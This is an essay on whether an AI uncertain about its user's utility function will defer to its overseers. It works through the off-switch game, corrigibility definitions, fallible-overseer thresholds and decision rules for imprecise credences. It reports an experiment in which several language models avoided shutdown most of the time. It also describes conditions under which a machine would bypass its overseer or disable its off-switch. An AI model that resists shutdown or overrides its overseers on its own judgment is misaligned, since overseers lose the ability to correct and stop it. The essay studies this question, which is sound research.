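# Imprecise credences about an AI's own objective and deference to overseers

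## Imprecise credences, unknown objectives and deference

An AI assistant that arranges travel may not know whether its user would welcome a particular purchase, such as an expensive hotel room. It can book the room, do nothing, or propose the booking and let her decide. A well-known hope in AI safety is that an assistant unsure of what its user wants will leave such decisions to her, since she is better placed to judge. The usual models represent the assistant's uncertainty as a single probability distribution over what she might want. A rival approach uses a set of distributions, none of which alone is the agent's real opinion. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise credences. Whether an AI with imprecise credences about its own objective would defer more readily to its overseers depends a good deal on what "defer" means and on how the AI chooses when the distributions in its set disagree.

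### Expected utility and sets of probabilities

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses a version of the hotel case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The assistant believes the booking's value to the user, Alice, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For booking, this is 10, so an assistant that maximises expected utility, and can only book or do nothing, will book.

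In a simpler version with two outcomes, the booking is worth 60 if Alice welcomes it and −40 if she doesn't. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. If the assistant has credence p that Alice would welcome the booking, the booking's expected utility is 60p − 40(1 − p), or 100p − 40. This is 10 again at p = 0.5, and the break-even point is p = 0.4.

The assistant may not have enough evidence to justify a probability of exactly 0.5. It may know about a few of Alice's past trips but nothing about her attitude to hotels at this price. For situations like this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes models that use a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The philosopher Isaac Levi called this a credal set. The entry compares it to a committee in which each member has a definite opinion on everything, and the whole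 committee represents the agent's state of belief.

Let the assistant's credal set contain every value of p from 0.2 to 0.8. The expected utility of booking then ranges from −20 (at p = 0.2) to 40 (at p = 0.8). The lowest value is called the lower expectation of booking, and the highest its upper expectation. Doing nothing has a lower and an upper expectation of 0, because it is worth 0 whatever Alice thinks of the hotel.

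These two numbers leave out some of the information in the set. Suppose the hotel also offers the room with a free breakfast, worth 1 more to Alice whether or not she likes the hotel. The expected value of that option ranges from −19 to 41, and that of the plain room from −20 to 40. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so they don't show that the room with breakfast has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

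To learn from evidence, the agent conditions each distribution separately, a procedure known as generalised conditioning. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, write the rule for a proposition H and evidence E as

P(H | E) = { Pr(H | E) : Pr ∈ P, Pr(E) ≠ 0 },

where P is the credal set. In words: update every distribution in the ordinary way, discard any that gave the evidence probability zero, and keep the results as the new set. Say the assistant finds out that Alice once chose a similar hotel for herself, and every distribution in its set makes this four times as likely if she would welcome the booking as if she wouldn't. Then 0.2 becomes 0.5, and 0.8 becomes about 0.94. The expected utility of booking now runs from 10 to 54, so the whole set favours it. Evidence is not always so obliging, and some of it leaves a credal set as wide as before or wider.

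### Why a set is different from a spread-out prior

A single distribution ranks the options however flat it is, because it gives each option one expected utility, and any two numbers are either equal or in some order. Suppose the assistant is unsure what p ought to be and spreads its belief evenly over the values from 0.2 to 0.8. Those values average 0.5, so booking has an expected utility of 10 and doing nothing has 0. The assistant books, just as it would if it had set p at 0.5. The credal set over the same values gives booking a range of expected utilities from −20 to 40, which includes the 0 for doing nothing, so it does not rank the two options.

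*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) states the general point for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. If the agent is uncertain about its reward function and cannot learn any more about it, it will behave exactly as it would if it were certain of the average reward function. The spread of a prior affects behaviour only when the agent can still learn something, as in the off-switch game, where a machine can wait for a human's verdict before it acts. A credal set has an average reward function for each of its distributions rather than a single one to substitute, and these averages can favour opposite actions.

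The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same contrast with two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody knows anything about the other. A single prior will typically give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. A credal set can give exactly 0.5 for the tested coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. Defenders of single priors correctly reply that new tosses would change the credence for the unknown coin much more than the credence for the tested one. But this can't explain why someone would rather bet on the tested coin today, since the two bets have the same expected value under a single prior.

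That preference can lead to choices that no single prior allows. In Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem, thirty of ninety marbles are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". An expected-utility maximiser with a single prior can't have both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set that fixes the probability of red at one third and lets that of blue vary from zero to two thirds can explain both preferences, if the agent also dislikes bets whose odds it doesn't know.

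A missing ranking also differs from a tie, which any small improvement to one option would break. If p were exactly 0.4, booking and doing nothing would both be worth 0, and the free breakfast would make booking the better option. For the assistant with the credal set, the breakfast shifts the range of expected values for booking from [−20, 40] to [−19, 41], which still includes 0, so the two options remain incomparable.

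### An objective that lies elsewhere

In the models discussed here, a machine can be uncertain about its own objective because its goal is to serve Alice's utility function, whatever that function is. A chess program, by contrast, has winning as its goal and can only be uncertain about how to win. The assistant's designers set the goal but don't specify the function, because Alice can't write it down in full. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she can communicate some of it and that the machine starts out uncertain about the rest. The machine has only evidence about the function, such as what Alice chooses, what she says and what she stops. It can't resolve its uncertainty by picking an objective, just as I can't find out your favourite food by picking one for you.

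*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a machine that learns a person's taste in risotto from eight, and then thirty, comparisons between recipes with different amounts of butter. The machine gets better at predicting her preferences, but it can never recover her utility function, because many functions produce the same preferences.

This matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Alice prefers a suite to a standard room and a standard room to a hostel. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 fit those preferences, and so do 10, 1 and 0. Now the assistant must choose between a standard room for certain and a waiting list with an even chance of the suite or the hostel. The standard room has the higher expected utility under the first set of numbers (9 against 5), and the waiting list has the higher expected utility under the second (5 against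 1). If Alice always picks what she prefers, watching her choose among certain outcomes will never favor one set over the other. Their relative probability stays where the prior set it, so the assistant's decision depends on a choice of prior that no amount of such evidence can check.

### Four things called deference

The word "deference" covers at least four kinds of behaviour, and an argument for one of them may fail for another.

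Handing over is the kind of deference in the opening example, where the assistant proposes the booking, Alice approves or rejects it, and her answer takes effect. Neth uses "defer" in this sense. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an AI that chooses between "play" and "ask". Despite its name, "ask" is a case of handing over, because it lets an overseer determine what happens. In that model, the AI's incentive to hand over comes from the rewards it learns, not from uncertainty about the human's reward function, so such uncertainty is only one possible reason for a machine to hand over.

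An assistant that asks Alice without deferring to her still makes the final decision. It updates its credences on her answer and then chooses, so it might book the hotel even after she says no. If it has a single prior and is certain that she knows what she wants, asking and deferring lead to the same choice, because it would follow her answer anyway. The choices can differ when the assistant suspects that she is mistaken, or when it uses a rule of choice under which her answer doesn't settle what it will do.

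Accepting shutdown is different again, because Alice may interrupt the assistant mid-task, when it has proposed nothing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the aim as an agent that shuts down on request in specified circumstances, does not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An earlier formulation by Elliott Thornley also forbids the agent to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad sensibly drops that condition, because an agent about to do something catastrophic might do well to encourage people to stop it. Much of the formal literature treats shutdown and handing over as the same thing. Neth equates Alice's rejection of a proposal with switching the machine off, and Benavoli and colleagues interpret any failure to hand over as disabling the off-switch. This makes theorems easier to prove, but an assistant could submit every purchase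 for approval and still resist being turned off for good.

Finally, epistemologists use "deference" to mean adopting an expert's opinions. Under the simplest principle, Reflection, you should match the expert's credence, so if the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7, yours should be 0.7 too. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) reject Reflection as a general account because nobody can satisfy it while leaving open that the expert is unsure of her own expertise. They propose that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with her opinions instead of your own. This brings adopting an expert's opinions close to handing her the decision, though it can be right to hand over a decision without copying her opinions. *Local Trust* describes an expert who is somewhat overconfident whenever she is 75% sure. You would do at least as well by letting her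 choose, whatever the stakes, but you would be wrong to copy her 75%. Dorst and colleagues also assume that the expert has one precise probability function in each possible situation, so their theory doesn't apply directly to an expert whose credences are imprecise.

Corrigibility is broader than any of these. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls an AI corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite a rational agent's default incentives to resist. Such an AI at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves its programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

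Some definitions are narrower, such as the one in *Corrigibility Transformation*, which calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels. Some proposals also make no use of uncertainty about the objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates safety from task performance and ranks safety higher, so that obeying the off-switch does not have to compete with the reward for completing the task.

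### Reasons for using sets, and a first doubt

The main argument for credal sets over human values is that there seems to be no principled way to choose one prior. Spreading belief evenly over the possibilities gives different results depending on how one describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a general argument to this effect to Jake Chandler. For example, suppose the assistant knows only that Alice values an hour of saved travel at between 10 and 40 dollars. An even spread over that range has an average of 25 dollars, so a hotel that saves her an hour for an extra 20 dollars is worth booking. Her taste can also be described by how much extra travel she would accept to save a dollar, which is between a fortieth and a tenth of an hour. An even spread over that range makes an hour worth about 18.50 dollars on average, so the same hotel is not worth booking. Both priors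 are meant to express ignorance of the same fact, and a credal set can include both without treating either as the neutral one.

A set can also represent the views of people who disagree, without merging them. Imagine that the assistant works for Alice and her partner Ben, who both regard good weather and a quiet hotel as independent. Alice gives each a probability of one third and Ben gives each two thirds. Averaging their probabilities gives one half for each and 5/18 for both together, but independence would require 1/4. The average therefore links weather and noise, though neither Alice nor Ben believes they are linked. The difficulty is more serious when they differ in their values as well as their credences. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that no single compromise, distinct from the views the two actually hold, can then be relied on to respect every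 preference they share.

These two arguments support sets with different meanings, and I think the difference is easy to underrate.

A set that expresses ignorance about Alice should shrink as the assistant gets to know her, but one that expresses disagreement between Alice and Ben may never shrink, because learning more about them may only confirm that they want different things. An assistant that puts off a decision until its set shrinks could therefore wait indefinitely.

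The first doubt about this approach is that a credal set alone does not determine a choice. If the expected value of booking ranges from −20 to 40 and that of doing nothing is 0, some distributions in the set favour booking and others favour doing nothing. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that this leads to paralysis. The encyclopedia's answer is that sets were adopted largely because they can represent incomparable options. That seems a fair defence of a theory of belief, but it is less reassuring to someone designing an assistant, which will end up either acting or doing nothing. The designer has to add a decision rule, and different rules give different results. Choosing the option with the highest lower expectation means not booking, while a rule that permits any option favoured by some distribution in the set allows both.

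An assistant that is undecided between booking and doing nothing will not necessarily turn to Alice. Handing the decision over to her is a further option with its own range of expected utilities, and the conflict between the other two does not by itself make it better than either. Neth accepts that designers might want AIs to cope without precise probabilities, but warns that imprecise credences can even remove an agent's incentive to learn what people want.

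All of this concerns idealised agents. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer architecture, the design behind today's large language models, "obviously corresponds to such decision rules". Exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general even for one distribution, and generalised conditioning requires it for every distribution in a set. Researchers can deliberately build agents around a related rule, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) does with a worst-case approach akin to credal sets, but language models have no such rule built in. It is also hard to infer a rule from their behaviour. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a series of maths problems, that their next step would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, including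 GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. A model could produce figures like these with a single prior, a credal set or neither.

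## Deference from a single prior

The best-known argument that uncertainty makes a machine defer to people uses a single probability distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present it as a game between a human and a robot, which here can be Alice and her travel assistant. The assistant moves first. It can act without giving Alice a say, for example by disabling its off-switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can hand the decision to Alice, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

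Let U be the value to Alice of the proposed action. Acting yields U and stopping yields 0. Handing the decision to Alice yields U if she lets the assistant go ahead and 0 if she doesn't. The assistant's payoffs are the same as Alice's, but she knows U, while the assistant has only a prior distribution over it.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Alice is rational, which in this game means that she approves the action if U is at least 0 and rejects it if U is negative. Handing over then pays max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. If the booking is worth 25 to her, she approves it and the payoff is 25, the same as for acting. If it is worth −25, she rejects it and the payoff is 0, the same as for stopping. So for every value of U,

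max(U, 0) ≥ U and max(U, 0) ≥ 0.

Inequalities that hold for every value of U also hold on average, whatever the prior. Therefore

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value under the assistant's prior. The left side is the expected utility of handing over. The right side is the expected utility of acting or of stopping, whichever is higher. Handing over is therefore never worse than either.

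To see when it is strictly better, split the expected value of the action into two parts. Let G = E[max(U, 0)] be the expected gain, which counts every negative value of U as zero. Let L = E[max(−U, 0)] be the expected loss, which counts every positive value as zero and the negative ones by their size. Acting is then worth G − L, stopping is worth 0, and handing over is worth G. Handing over beats acting by L, because Alice blocks every harmful action, and it beats stopping by G, because she lets every beneficial one through. Its advantage over the next-best option, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Δ, is the smaller of the two:

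Δ = min(G, L).

The assistant gains from handing over exactly when it gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. If it is sure of the sign, it neither gains nor loses by handing over.

The assistant has a reason to defer only if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A prior that spreads U evenly from 10 to 110 is as wide as one that spreads it from −40 to 60, but under the first, L is zero and the assistant has no reason to consult anyone. This is easy to miss in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' plots, where a wider prior always strengthens the incentive to defer and a mean further from zero always weakens it. Those plots use normal distributions, which put some probability on both sides of zero whatever the mean.

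In the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone and no reason to press it itself. This improved on a 2015 attempt by Nate Soares and colleagues to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. At best, they could make the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

### The hotel example

In Stuart Russell's hotel case, where U is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, the assistant assigns probability 0.6 to Alice welcoming the booking, with an average value of 30 if she does, so G = 0.6 × 30 = 18. It assigns probability 0.4 to her not welcoming it, with an average value of −20, so L = 0.4 × 20 = 8. Booking outright is worth 18 − 8 = 10, as before. Handing the decision to Alice is worth 18, which is 8 more because she would prevent the bad bookings.

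Neth also considers a more confident assistant, which spreads U evenly from −10 to 90 and so is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40. Handing over is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because it avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The assistant still hands over, which fits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' point that their reasoning survives high confidence. But the margin has fallen from 8 units to half a unit, so even a small drawback to consulting Alice could outweigh it.

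### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that Alice knows U, chooses rationally and makes the final decision, and that consulting her loses no utility. It also assumes that the assistant maximises the expected value of her utility function. Strictly, the result depends on what the assistant believes about Alice. If it wrongly believed that she couldn't judge hotels, it might bypass her.

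Alice's choice must also depend on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this by replacing her with a chance event that approves the action with a fixed probability q, whatever the action is worth. Handing over is then worth q × E[U], which is never more than the better of stopping, worth 0, and acting, worth E[U], so the robot has no reason to welcome random interruptions. It has a reason to accept Alice's "no" because that is evidence that the action is bad. The paper compares this argument to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

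The game unrealistically makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it can from them, and then decide for itself.

The proof depends little on the prior, because handing over does at least as well as either acting or stopping for each value of U. Two assistants with completely different priors would therefore both be willing to hand over, and would disagree only about how much there was to gain. If consulting Alice itself reduces utility, or if she sometimes makes mistakes, the choice can depend on the prior.

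### When consulting has a cost

Suppose each consultation costs c, perhaps because Alice is busy and the room may sell out. Handing over is now worth G − c. It is at least as good as acting if c is no more than L, and at least as good as stopping if c is no more than G. The assistant should therefore hand over when

c ≤ min(G, L).

In Russell's example the limit is 8. For Neth's confident assistant it is 0.5.

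When consulting Alice reduces the payoff by c, no option is best for every value of U. If she values the room at 30, for example, consulting her yields 30 − c, while booking without asking yields 30. Whether consulting her is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely such cases are under the prior.

The simpler version of the case, in which the booking is worth either 60 or −40, shows how. With credence p that Alice would welcome it, G = 60p and L = 40(1 − p), and the condition becomes

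c/60 ≤ p ≤ 1 − c/40.

At a cost of 6, the assistant hands the decision to Alice if p is between 0.1 and 0.85. Below 0.1 it drops the idea without mentioning it, and above 0.85 it books without asking. A higher cost narrows this range until, at a cost of 24, only the break-even point of p = 0.4 remains. Consulting Alice is worth most when the assistant would otherwise be indifferent between booking and doing nothing.

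Benavoli and colleagues derive a similar condition for a machine that learns from a person's stated preferences. They set the penalty for a message as a fraction of the value of the person's current option, because utilities learned from comparisons have no absolute scale. Only the extra message needed to hand over the decision affects the machine's choice, because the earlier messages have already been sent. With any such penalty, a machine that is certain of the person's utilities never hands over the decision, even to someone perfectly rational. They advise people who want to keep an off-switch not to penalise communication. This advice is sound for the machine's reward, but a designer can't eliminate the time it takes to answer.

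### An overseer who makes mistakes

The simplest fallible overseer gets the decision wrong with the same probability ε whatever the stakes. She approves a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, which makes handing over worth (1 − ε)G − εL. Comparing this with acting and with stopping gives the condition

ε ≤ min(G, L) / (G + L).

In Russell's example, the assistant should defer to Alice as long as her error rate is below 8/26, or about 31%. For the confident assistant the threshold is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, and few people are that reliable about anything. The calculation is the same whether Alice makes the mistake or the assistant mishears her over a bad line, a possibility Neth raises. If consulting her also reduces utility by c, the condition for deferring becomes c + ε(G + L) ≤ min(G, L).

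People may be better at spotting bad proposals than at recognising good ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for this with separate error rates. Their result, restated here in terms of losses and gains, is that handing over beats acting when

P(U < 0) × r₋ × ℓ > P(U ≥ 0) × (1 − r₊) × g.

Here r₋ is the probability that Alice rejects a bad action, r₊ is the probability that she approves a good one, ℓ is the average size of the loss from a bad action, and g is the average gain from a good one. The left side is the expected harm she prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit she blocks. The assistant needs only these four numbers and the probability that U is positive.

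Wängberg and colleagues get this result by treating a fallible human as a rational one who, with some probability, has exactly the opposite utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that a person who minimises her own utility is unrealistic. This objection seems weak to me here, because with only two options any mistake means choosing the worse one, however we model the person.

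A more serious limitation is that the formula does not account for how much is at stake when Alice errs, though Wängberg and colleagues present it as covering any pattern of mistakes. For the confident assistant, U is spread evenly from −10 to 90. Suppose Alice always chooses wrongly when the stakes are below 5 in either direction and always correctly otherwise. She then errs on one in eighteen of the good bookings and half of the bad ones. With these rates, the formula values handing over at 38, which is less than the 40 for booking outright. But her mistakes all occur when little is at stake, and adding up the value of what she would actually approve gives 40.25, so the assistant should hand over. The formula's five numbers are enough only if, among good actions and among bad ones, Alice is as likely to err when much is at stake as when little is.

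Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which mistakes do become rarer as the stakes rise. Alice approves the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic she is. At β = 10, she approves a booking worth 5 about 62% of the time and one worth 50 about 99% of the time. As β approaches zero she becomes fully rational, and as it grows without limit her decisions approach coin tosses. If the assistant's prior is normal with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to hand over is

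Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of the approval curve, which measures how strongly Alice's decision responds to the value of the action, and C is the event that she overrules what the assistant would have done alone. The term |μ| P(C) is what the assistant would expect to lose if she overruled it for reasons unrelated to U. The other term is the benefit of her responsiveness, and it grows with the assistant's uncertainty.

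If μ is zero, the assistant has no opinion for Alice to overrule, and handing the decision to her is always optimal. If σ is zero, the assistant thinks it already knows U, and any chance that Alice will make a mistake is a reason to bypass her. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off-switch, because the car knows well what it is supposed to do and the child can't judge whether to stop it.

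A designer might respond by making the machine very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers, each of whom gives the robot a noisy indication of what an action is worth to them. The designer can strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by programming it to treat these indications as noisier than they are. But the robot produces the most value for customers when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and that value falls as the designer adds more uncertainty. It falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from, because a robot that hardly knows what its customer wants is also bad at choosing which action to propose.

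### Learning from stated preferences

So far the prior has been given, but Benavoli and colleagues also explain where the machine's uncertainty comes from. They recast the off-switch problem as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. The person's message is a list of comparisons, such as the earlier ones between risotto recipes. The machine starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over utility functions, and updates it on the comparisons. It then chooses among implementing a new option x, keeping the person's current option o, and letting her decide between them.

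The current option here has an uncertain value rather than a fixed value of 0, but the central argument barely changes. A rational person picks whichever option is better for her, so handing her the decision yields the larger of the two utilities. By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of the larger utility is at least the larger of the two expected utilities. Handing over the decision is therefore always optimal for a machine that is uncertain about a rational person's utilities, and a machine that is certain loses nothing by doing so.

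Benavoli and colleagues then consider a person with bounded rationality, who finds it hard to tell similar options apart. They model this by adding random noise to each utility before she compares them, so she often confuses options of nearly equal value but rarely makes a large mistake. Suppose the machine is certain of her utilities, μ(x) and μ(o), and expects her to choose x with probability p. It then values handing over at

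pμ(x) + (1 − p)μ(o).

Since p is strictly between 0 and 1, the expected utility of handing over is below the larger of the two utilities whenever they differ, so the machine would do better to choose the option with the larger utility itself. A machine will therefore hand over to a boundedly rational person only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

In this case, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. An uncertain machine must still weigh what its overseer knows against the mistakes she might make, and it may decide to act without her. The machine must also represent its uncertainty, because a neural network that produces only a single best estimate of her utilities behaves as if it were certain of them, even if the estimate is poor.

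Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations to see how this works with real learning methods. In each one, they drew a random utility function from a Gaussian process and used it to generate 30 noisy preferences. They then computed the machine's best decision under four ways of learning from those preferences. The first kept only the most probable utility function, which they regard as equivalent to training an ordinary neural network. Two others, Laplace's method and expectation propagation, used Gaussian approximations to the machine's updated beliefs. The fourth drew samples from the updated beliefs without assuming they were Gaussian.

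The machine with the single best estimate never handed over. The other three each did so in some simulations, and they chose to act, do nothing or hand over in only slightly different proportions. The method without the Gaussian simplification came closest to the optimal decisions.

The first of these results follows from the theorem, which rules out deference by a machine that ignores its uncertainty. The similarity of the other three methods is more informative, since it suggests that an approximation that needs little computation preserves most of the incentive to defer. However, the simulated people were convenient to model, because their tastes were drawn from the same family of functions that the machine used to model them. The theory also assumes that both sides know the machine's prior, which Benavoli and colleagues think unlikely in practice. They suggest looking for priors that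 favour deference, particularly where the stakes are high.

Some of what looks like noise may come from requiring people to choose. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues show that someone who must choose between two options she finds incomparable can appear irrational to the machine, because she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Companies that train language models on choices between pairs of answers usually require people to pick one.

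### Assistance games in 2026

The off-switch game is an assistance game, a model in which a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows. Several papers from 2026 change an assumption of the original game. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), for instance, gives the machine private knowledge too, such as what a software agent has learned by reading code that its supervisor hasn't seen.

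In the off-switch game, Alice can say no, and the assistant can't misunderstand her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that must infer what a person wants from her actions. The robot and the person take turns adding blocks to a structure, and she wants one of two possible shapes. At one point, the shape she wants needs a block at the side next, while the other shape could take one either at the side or on top. She puts a block at the side.

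A robot that assumes she is building without trying to inform it reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have made the same move half the time. If its credence in her actual goal was b before the move, that credence rises only to 2b/(1 + b). A credence of 1/4 becomes 0.4, so the robot still thinks the other shape is more likely and finishes that one. It would also have finished the wrong shape if she had put her block on top. If b starts below 1/3, she cannot prevent this, even though she is perfectly rational and the robot updates its single prior correctly given its assumptions.

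A robot that treats Alice's move as a deliberate signal does better. It can infer that she would have put the block on top if she had wanted the other shape, so a block at the side indicates the shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, a person can convey any goal in one move to a robot that interprets moves this way, whatever the robot believed beforehand. A veto would also have stopped the wrong shape, but the block-building game doesn't include one, which shows how much the original theorem depends on Alice making the final decision.

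*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) drops the assumptions that the human's preferences stay fixed and that both sides already know what her actions mean. The assistant sees her actions and how well each round turns out, but never her preferences, which can change between rounds, so the two have to learn to coordinate as they go. The paper gives efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, achieve at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, and most computer scientists believe they are not. A human and an assistant who want exactly the same thing may therefore still fall well short of the best they could do together, because working out how to cooperate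 is too hard to compute.

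## What each decision rule says about acting, deferring and stopping

Most of the debate among statisticians, economists and philosophers is about six rules for choosing with a credal set. All six maximise expected utility when the set contains a single distribution, but they differ in which axiom of expected utility theory they give up when it contains more than one.

In the definitions below, K is the credal set, E_P[f] is the expected utility of option f under a distribution P in K, and low(f) and high(f) are the lower and upper expectations of f.

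### Rules that rank every option

The worst-case rule, or Γ-maximin, is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation:

choose f to maximise low(f).

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, likens this to playing against an opponent who picks the worst distribution in the set for you. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin defended the rule in 1982, as Bradley and Steele note, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1989. Their axioms keep completeness, which requires that for any two options, either one is better or they tie. They weaken independence, which requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it when a chance device might replace both with the same third option.

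*How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (Bradley 2015) uses a fair die and a coin of unknown bias to show how independence fails. If the die lands odd, option c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, while option d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. If the die lands even, both pay nothing on heads and £6 on tails. Considering only the odd rolls, the worst-case rule selects d, which guarantees £2. Over the whole game, c has an expected value of £5 on heads and £3 on tails, against £1 and £7 for d, so the rule selects c. The payment on even rolls is the same for both options, but it reverses the choice because it makes up for c's weakness on tails.

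Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases:

choose f to maximise α × low(f) + (1 − α) × high(f),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives the worst-case rule. Setting it to 0 gives the most optimistic rule, Γ-maximax, which looks only at the upper expectation. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the idea to a discussion paper of 1951 about choice under ignorance, which Hurwicz later reworked with Kenneth Arrow. They proved, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) summarises it, that under four axioms and some regularity conditions a choice under ignorance can depend only on the best and worst consequences of each option. The version for credal sets puts expectations in place of consequences. Like the worst-case rule, it gives up independence. It also needs a value for α, and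 nothing the assistant learns about Alice will supply one.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available under the same distribution:

regret(f) = the largest value, for any P in K, of (the highest E_P[g] of any option g) − E_P[f].

The rule is to choose the option with the smallest regret. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, credit the original idea to Niehans and Savage, and the axioms for sets of priors to Hayashi and Stoye. Their definition differs slightly from Bradley's formula above because they first compare an option with whatever would have been best in each state of the world, then average over the states.

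Minimax regret satisfies independence if the same mixing applies to every option on the menu. It violates menu independence, the principle that adding a new option shouldn't change how two existing ones compare. Halpern and Leung's example has the same structure as the off-switch game. A robot delivering a thousand cupcakes has fallen down some stairs and broken either one or ten of them. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, and going back is worth 0. The robot can also open the box, count the broken cupcakes and then choose the better option, which lowers the value of the outcome by 4,999. The largest regret is 10,000 for either continuing or going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot checks.

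Adding a reckless option with twice the gains and losses of continuing changes the robot's decision, even though the robot won't choose that option. Regret in the good case is now measured against 20,000 instead of 10,000. The largest regret for checking rises to 14,999, while the largest for continuing stays at 10,000, so the robot continues without looking in the box. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* counts this kind of reversal as a convincing reason to reject the rule.

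### Rules that only exclude options

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, does not rank the options at all. An option f is permitted if

there is a P in K such that E_P[f] ≥ E_P[g] for every option g.

The assistant may choose any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one probability function in its credal set. This rule goes back to Levi's *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974).

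Maximality is more permissive. It excludes f only if

there is an option g such that E_P[g] > E_P[f] for every P in K.

Peter Walley named maximality, though others had studied the rule before him. An option is E-admissible if some single distribution gives it at least as much expected utility as every rival, whereas maximality allows a different distribution for each rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but a compromise that isn't best under any distribution can be maximal without being E-admissible.

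Both rules give up completeness and keep independence, since mixing two options with the same third one never changes which of them has the higher expected value under a given distribution. Bradley prefers maximality, because E-admissibility can exclude an option that it permits in every pairwise choice. Suppose one bet on a coin of unknown bias wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, and another does the reverse. E-admissibility permits not betting when only one of the bets is on offer, but not when both are, because whatever the bias, at least one of them has an expected value of £2.50 or more.

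Maximality has the opposite fault of excluding too little. Suppose one bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays £1 if the next ten all do, plus a penny whatever happens. The second looks clearly worse, but maximality permits it because it is a penny better if heads is impossible. Bradley nevertheless concludes that the options maximality rules out are the only ones it is always safe to rule out. Bradley and Steele go further and suggest that maximality may be the only plausible rule for imprecise credences.

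Interval dominance looks only at the ranges. It excludes f if

there is an option g such that low(g) > high(f).

In 1983 Henry Kyburg discussed a stricter principle, which allows an option to be chosen only if its worst case is at least as good as the best case of every other option. Often no option passes that test, and Kyburg changed his mind after comments from Teddy Seidenfeld. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, work out the axioms behind this way of comparing options. It gives up completeness, and it also gives up monotonicity, which is the principle that an option with a better outcome in every state of the world is the better option. Giving up monotonicity is much more drastic than giving up completeness, and it matters a good deal for deference.

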